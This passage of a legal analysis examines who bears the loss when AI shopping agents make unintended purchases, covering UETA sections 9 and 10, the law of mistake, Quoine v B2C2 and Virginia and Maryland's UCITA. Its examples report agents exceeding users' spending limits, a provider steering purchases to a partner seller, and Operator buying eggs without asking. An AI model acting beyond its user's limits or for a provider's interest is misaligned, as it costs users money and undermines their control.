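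The other difficulty is that instructions can be ambiguous. In 1999, Kerr thought nobody would give electronic devices authority in terms open to more than one reading, because the devices were programmed. People now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, so it may be unclear whether "under $100" includes shipping and import duty, or whether the limit still applies if no shop has the user's size for less. A court can examine what a human assistant reasonably understood by such an instruction, but with an AI agent it would have to consider what a reasonable person would have understood. That test is workable but leaves more room for argument than Kerr expected.

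The UN's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting limits the tool view without treating software as a legal agent. Under its rule on unexpected actions, a party may not rely on an automated system's action if that party knew or should have known that the other party, to whom the law attributes the action, could not reasonably have expected it. The rule would cover Kerr's buyer who knowingly accepts an unintended offer. It would probably not help the user with the shoes, because the merchant saw only an ordinary order. An American court could borrow the Model Law's reasoning but would not have to follow it.

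### What the provider should answer for

So far the provider, which built the AI agent and could perhaps have stopped it from overspending, has paid nothing. Proskauer sees a possible argument for the user in section 14's comment on "programing and use", because the provider that programs an AI agent and the user can have conflicting interests. The comment on section 9 could also support a similar argument, since it contrasts the machine with the person "operating or programing" it.

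Proskauer's example of a conflict of interest is a provider that programs its AI agent to buy from a preferred shop even if the shop's offer isn't the best value for the user. In a similar example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the AI agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys at $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has kept to its instructions, yet the user has lost $25 and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Proskauer doubts that a modest conflict like this would shift liability for a transaction to the programmer, but expects larger ones to raise harder questions.

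Kolt offers a more general basis for holding providers liable. Several companies may help build and run an AI agent, and each can blame the others or the software. Kolt warns that simply applying agency law could make this worse, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. A company might therefore escape liability by controlling its AI agent less. Kolt would instead consider who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

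In the shoe example, that test points mostly to the provider. The provider has the results of its own safety tests and can change the design, for instance by adding a check that blocks any payment above the user's limit. The user can phrase the request more clearly or insist on approving each purchase, but can't fix the software.

The merchant wants the price of the shoes, but the provider never agreed to buy any. Kolt writes about liability for harm, and says expressly that the article isn't concerned with applying agency law directly to AI agents. As Kerr notes, the other side has no contract with the software's developer, so a claim against the developer would have to be in tort. Provider responsibility is therefore more useful for deciding who bears the loss after the merchant has been paid. The user would owe the merchant £250 and could then try to recover the excess from the provider.

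That attempt may fail because of the provider's terms of service, which Proskauer expects courts to consult first. The terms for the early AI devices it reviewed generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to indemnify the provider. A court might refuse to enforce such terms if they were hidden or unconscionable. Competition may also make the terms more favorable to users. In 2023 the major providers of generative AI began to protect users against certain intellectual property claims, and Proskauer thinks similar terms could emerge for AI agents.

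### Limits that work before the money is spent

Desai and Riedl think that much of the legal debate overlooks how online commerce already works. An AI agent can't buy anything unless the merchant's and the bank's systems accept the transaction, and those systems have their own limits. In one of their examples, a historian tells an AI agent to acquire works on an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, a price produced by two sellers' competing pricing programs. The historian's card company declines the payment because it exceeds the credit limit.

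For smaller purchases, Desai and Riedl point to bank alerts, which a customer can set for any transaction over $250, and to chargebacks, which let a customer contest a card payment afterwards. They also expect market pressure to help, because if a provider's AI agents cause too many returns and chargebacks, merchants and banks can refuse to deal with those agents.

This argument is persuasive for the $24 million book but less so for the shoes. Most credit limits would allow a £250 payment, and an alert may arrive after the merchant has accepted the order. A chargeback returns the money but doesn't decide whether the user owed it. Many errors will involve even less money. Riedl and Desai, for example, mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. Lawsuits over such small sums are unlikely, so a merchant's returns policy will usually matter more than section 9.

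South and colleagues propose a system that would make the user's limit part of the transaction. At present, a user can write a budget into the prompt, but the AI agent may ignore it and the merchant never sees it. In the proposed system, the user would issue the agent a cryptographically signed digital credential. Merchants could use it to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted this kind of action. The system would build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people give an application access to an account. It would also translate permissions written in ordinary language into precise rules that a computer can enforce.

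Such a credential would be evidence of attribution under section 9(a), because it ties the order to the user. But it would also show the shoe merchant the limits of the agent's authority. A merchant that accepted a £250 order under a credential for $100 could hardly claim that the agent appeared to have authority, and a court would consider the credential among the circumstances under section 9(b).

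But users may not want merchants to see their spending limit. A shop that knows a customer will pay up to $100 has little reason to offer the shoes for $80. It might be better for the bank or payment company to hold the limit and reject anything above it. The merchant would then learn only that the payment had failed, and the £250 order would probably never go through.

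## Which errors let a party undo the transaction

A user whose AI agent has placed a binding order may still be able to undo it. Section 10 of the Act lets a party avoid (cancel the legal effect of) some electronic records because of a change or error. It has specific rules for two situations and leaves the rest to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. The statutory text gives users a much narrower right to reverse their AI agents' purchases than some lawyers think.

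### Changes and errors in transmission

Section 10 applies only to changes and errors in electronic records that arise in a "transmission between parties". In the official comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws uses an example to distinguish a change from an error. If a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's own computer system turns the number into 1,000, that is a change. If the buyer types 1,000 by mistake and sends the message before noticing, that is an error. The wrong number arises on the buyer's side in both cases, so "transmission" covers more than faults that occur while the message is in transit.

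The order for the £250 running shoes is harder to fit within section 10, because the AI agent chose that pair and its order reached the merchant exactly as written. The agent made a bad choice rather than garbling a message, although the user could argue that $100 became £250 much as 100 widgets became 1,000. Proskauer similarly distinguishes an inadvertent or electronic error from "an abrogation of the user's wishes". If the shoe order falls outside section 10, the law of mistake still applies.

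Paragraph (1) covers parties who have agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If only one party follows the procedure, and the other would have detected the change or error by following it too, the party that followed it may avoid the record. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree that the seller will send every order back for the buyer to check. The seller skips this step and ships 1,000 widgets, which is the wrong number. The buyer can avoid the order whether a person or a machine made the error, because the seller was in the best position to prevent it.

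This is the only rule in section 10 that directly lets a party avoid a record because of a machine's error. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests using it for spending limits. A consumer and a retailer would agree on a limit for the consumer's AI agent, and the retailer would verify any larger purchase with the consumer. If the retailer didn't, the consumer could reverse the purchase.

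That could work, but only if the merchant has agreed to the procedure. The shoe merchant didn't know about the $100 limit and hadn't agreed to check it. A merchant that had promised to check signed credentials, like those South and colleagues propose, would meet this condition. The user's side must follow the procedure too. If the parties had agreed that the AI agent would also check the limit, and it didn't, the merchant could reply that neither side had complied.

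### An individual's own error

Paragraph (2) applies without a prior agreement. An individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" may avoid the resulting record if that electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The drafters reasoned that two people dealing with each other have a better chance of correcting an error before anyone acts on it, whereas when a machine handles the transaction, the merchant may ship the goods before the error is corrected.

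In the standard case, a buyer types 1,000 instead of 100 on a merchant's website that has no confirmation screen. The site is the merchant's electronic agent, and the buyer can avoid the order. Paragraph (2) does not apply if the site displays the order and asks the buyer to confirm it, even if the buyer clicks without looking. The same is true if the merchant sends a confirmation that the buyer must accept before the transaction is complete. A buyer who approves the wrong number can rely only on the law of mistake and has a weak case under it.

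Even without a confirmation screen, the buyer must meet three conditions on learning of the error:

- The buyer must promptly tell the merchant about the error and say that they did not intend to be bound by the order.
- The buyer must take reasonable steps to return the widgets, or to destroy them if the merchant says so.
- The buyer must not have used the widgets or received any benefit or value from them.

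Whether the buyer acted promptly depends on the circumstances, including how easily they can reach the merchant. The last condition is the strictest. A buyer who wears the shoes loses the right to avoid the order. Someone who buys information by mistake may lose that right as soon as they have access to the information, because they cannot return what they learned from it. The buyer also loses the right if the goods change in value before the buyer can first return them, because a return would no longer restore the merchant's original position.

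Under paragraph (4), a merchant cannot remove this protection by contract. The drafters saw no reason to allow it, because a merchant can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

### The same order through an AI agent

The widget order becomes more complicated once an AI agent is involved.

| How 100 widgets became 1,000 | Who erred | Rule in section 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer mistypes on a site without a confirmation screen | Individual | Paragraph (2): the buyer may avoid the order |
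| Buyer mistypes, then confirms the order on screen | Individual | Paragraph (3): law of mistake |
| User's AI agent alters a correct instruction | Machine | Paragraph (1) if the parties agreed on a procedure, otherwise (3) |
| User mistypes to the AI agent, which relays the number | Individual | Probably paragraph (3), though (2) is arguable |
| Merchant's AI agent records the wrong number | Machine | Paragraph (1) if the parties agreed on a procedure, otherwise (3) |

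An AI agent that alters a correct instruction acts almost exactly like the buyer's computer in the comment's example of a change. In Proskauer's modern version, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Paragraph (2) doesn't help this user, whose instruction was correct, because it "applies only to errors made by individuals", according to comment 4. Under the same comment, an electronic agent's mistake is a "system error", which is governed by paragraph (1) or the law of mistake.

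Paragraph (2) requires an error by an "individual", while section 9 concerns a "person", which includes companies. This difference weakens an argument the user might make, that the agent's errors are the user's own because section 9 treats an electronic agent's acts as those of the person using it. The argument has a better chance in Vermont, where the Vermont Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2019) also covers an error "on the part of the individual". A court could perhaps stretch those words to cover an error by the individual's software.

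If the user mistypes a number and the AI agent passes it on unchanged, an individual has made the error, but it is unclear whether the user made it while dealing with the merchant's electronic agent. If the AI agent is only a tool, one could say that the user dealt with the merchant's site through it, as through a keyboard. However, the comments describe paragraph (2) as covering an individual and a machine, and here both sides use machines. The merchant's site may also have displayed a confirmation page that only the AI agent read. The user would argue that this gave no *individual* a chance to correct the error, but the merchant seems to have the better argument, that it offered the chance and the user sent software to take it.

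When the merchant's AI agent turns a correct order for 100 into 1,000, the user hardly needs section 10, because the original order shows what the user agreed to buy. A merchant is more likely to want relief if its AI agent quotes too low a price. A company isn't an individual, so it can't use paragraph (2) and must rely on an agreed procedure or the law of mistake. Some sellers accept the loss. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honored the wrong prices that his company's AI tools had quoted and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

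The merchant receives the same order for 1,000 widgets whether the user mistyped or the AI agent altered the number. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that providers keep logs of what their AI agents do and why, partly to show that the user authorized a purchase. The same logs could show whether the user or the agent made the error.

### The claim that users can reverse an AI agent's purchases

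Stern and Greenwood read paragraph (2) much more generously in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a post for Stanford's legal technology center CodeX. In their view, customers can reverse a mistaken purchase if their AI agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and the provider's disclaimers can't take that right away. One of their examples is an AI agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise says that individuals may avoid an AI agent's transactions if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, "even if the user made the error".

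That last phrase reverses the condition in paragraph (2), which applies only if the individual made the error. The paragraph therefore doesn't cover an AI agent that buys 100 mugs on its own. The opportunity to correct the error must also come from the electronic agent "of another person", which in an ordinary online purchase means the merchant's site.

The best defence of Stern and Greenwood's reading is that the AI agent belongs to the provider, which built it and runs it. A user who mistypes an instruction has therefore arguably made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. This argument still wouldn't help with the mugs, but it might help a user who typed 1,000 instead of 100.

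It is hard to tell which record that user could avoid. Under paragraph (2), the user must notify "the other person", who received the erroneous record. If that person is the provider, the record is the user's instruction, and avoiding it affects only the user and the provider. The merchant holds a different record, the order. If the user could avoid the order instead, the merchant would lose its sale because someone else's software lacked a confirmation screen. The drafters meant paragraph (2) to encourage the party acting through an electronic agent to build in safeguards, and a merchant can't build them into a provider's product. The duty to return the goods also assumes that "the other person" supplied them.

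The defence would also weaken the merchant's claim that the user is bound by the order, because that claim relies on the AI agent having acted as the user's electronic agent. If it was the provider's electronic agent instead, the user could argue that they had made no contract with the merchant and would not need section 10.

Stern and Greenwood's reading does work when the merchant supplies the AI agent. A shopper who mistypes a quantity to Amazon's own assistant while buying from Amazon is dealing with the seller's electronic agent. It is less clear whether the reading works for checkout inside another provider's chatbot. If a merchant has arranged to sell through the chatbot, the user could argue that it acts for the merchant too. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on the arrangement between the merchant and the provider.

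Maine's wording is slightly more favorable to users. The Maine Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* refers to the electronic agent "of a person" rather than "of another person", so the user's own AI agent could literally qualify. But the individual must still have made the error and must notify "the other person". The legislature probably didn't intend the difference in wording to create a new right against merchants.

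Proskauer says, more cautiously, that section 10 "may be relevant" to misunderstood prompts and AI hallucinations, and that otherwise the parties' contract and general contract law apply. No author seems to have answered Stern and Greenwood directly, and no reported decision seems to have applied section 10. Stern and Greenwood call the implications of these rules "largely untested".

Their practical advice is sound even if their reading is wrong. They want providers to let users review and correct a purchase before it becomes final, and they say a user who then lets an error stand has arguably ratified the purchase. Desai and Riedl similarly suggest that an AI agent should explain its understanding of the task before it does anything irreversible. Asking "did you mean 1,000?" would catch the user's typing error, but the finished order must also be checked to catch errors the agent made itself.

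Such checks can fail. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but it bought a *Washington Post* reporter the $31 eggs without asking. Paragraph (2) probably wouldn't have helped the reporter, since Operator made the error.

*UETA Agent* (Kesselman and Greenwood, 2025) presents demonstration software based on section 10 and Greenwood's longer article, *UETA and LLM Agents*. AI agents order from a simulated seller, and each order has a one-in-ten chance of needing approval. A human operator can approve the flagged orders or reverse those that went wrong. Support for three-party agreements was still listed as future work. Their legal argument is also hardest to apply to these agreements, where the user, provider and merchant may each be "the other person".

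### The law of mistake

Most errors by a user's AI agent therefore fall under paragraph (3), which leaves them to the parties' contract and other law. The Massachusetts General Court's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* omits the Act's express mention of the law of mistake. The omission probably changes little, because "other law" naturally includes the law of mistake.

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law. Section 153 lets a party who alone was mistaken avoid a contract if four conditions hold. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that hurts the mistaken party. That party must not bear the risk of the mistake. Finally, enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

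In the earlier example, an AI agent turns a correct instruction for 100 widgets into an order for 1,000. The user assumed that the order was for 100 and now owes ten times as much. The first two conditions are easy to meet here, so the result depends on who bears the risk of the error and what the merchant had reason to know.

Under section 154 of the Restatement, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the contract places it there, if the party went ahead aware that its knowledge was limited, or if a court finds it reasonable to place the risk there. Stern and Greenwood ask whether a provider's disclaimer would be enough to put the risk on the user. It shouldn't be enough in a dispute between the user and the merchant, because the disclaimer is in a different contract. A term in the merchant's own contract would matter more. Paragraph (4) prevents the merchant from excluding the law of mistake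 altogether, but that law lets parties allocate risks, so a court would have to decide whether the term excludes the law or allocates a risk under it.

Even without such a term, a court would probably place the risk of an ordinary-looking error on the user. A user who lets an AI agent buy without approval knows that they won't see the order and has decided to go ahead anyway. The user also chose the agent and could have asked for an approval step.

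The user has a stronger case if the order looked wrong to the merchant. Stern and Greenwood imagine an AI agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. If the agent's note to the hotel mentions the conference in Texas, the hotel arguably had reason to know of the mistake. Similarly, if a household that has always bought 100 widgets orders 1,000, a court would be reluctant to make it bear a risk that the merchant could see. The shoe merchant saw nothing odd about someone buying a £250 pair of shoes, so that user probably can't undo the purchase under the law of mistake.

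### What a merchant knows when software takes the order

A human clerk might have questioned the order for 1,000 widgets, but an automated shop may have no one to review it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided how to judge a party's knowledge of a mistake when programs made the contracts.

B2C2 used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices. Orders became scarce, and the exchange's system began to close the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed Ether. It bought Ether for them at the best price available, which was a fallback price in B2C2's software. That price was about 10 Bitcoin per Ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine canceled the 13 trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and Quoine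 argued that the customers' mistake invalidated the trades.

The majority rejected that defence. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges looked at its programmer's state of mind. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was acting to exploit such a mistake. They considered what he knew up to the moment of contract, so the defence can still succeed against a programmer who discovers an error and lets the program run to profit from it. B2C2's programmer, however, had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades.

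Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any human trader who saw the trades would have recognized a fundamental mistake. B2C2 did so the next morning, when it e-mailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. He would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades because nobody had yet suffered from relying on them and no third party's interests were involved.

The user with the 1,000-widget order would probably lose under the majority's test. The designer of the merchant's site surely knew that some large orders are errors, but many buyers do want 1,000 widgets. Lord Mance's approach would help the user if the quantity was obviously absurd and the user complained before the widgets shipped.

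Singapore law requires actual knowledge of the mistake, or constructive knowledge together with unconscionable conduct. An American court has an easier test to apply, because under section 153 "reason to know" of the mistake is enough. The court can judge that from the information the merchant held, such as the buyer's past orders, without having to determine what a programmer knew.

That matters more if the merchant also uses an AI agent. Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, argues that *Quoine* leaves a gap for systems that may respond differently to the same input, because their programmers can't reasonably foresee what they will do. But Tan's definition excludes systems that stop learning once deployed, including the models behind many current AI agents. The majority's method also fits those systems poorly, because nobody at the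 merchant decided how the model should respond to an order for 1,000 widgets. An AI sales agent might even log that the quantity looks odd and then accept the order. If the agent is only a tool, the log entry doesn't count as anyone's knowledge, but it is good evidence that the merchant had reason to know.

### A statute that names electronic mistake

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law from the same period as UETA, gives users of AI agents more protection from errors than UETA does. It covers deals in software and digital information, and only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, two electronic agents can form a contract, but a court "may grant appropriate relief" if their operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". The user doesn't have to show that a human made the error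 or that a confirmation screen was missing. The court can also choose the remedy, so it could perhaps reduce an order instead of canceling it.

Maryland's version has a separate defence for consumers. According to the text in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, a consumer is not bound by an unintended message caused by an electronic error. The consumer must give prompt notice, return or destroy the information, and not have benefited from it. These conditions are much like UETA's, but the passage doesn't require the consumer to have been dealing with another person's electronic agent.

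These provisions make it harder to read a similar right into UETA. The Uniform Law Commission expressly provided relief for a machine's mistake in its rules for software, but in UETA it left such mistakes to agreed procedures and general law. In Virginia, a user whose AI agent orders 1,000 software licenses instead of 100 can ask for relief under an express provision. If the agent makes the same mistake when ordering widgets, the user must usually prove a case under the law of mistake.
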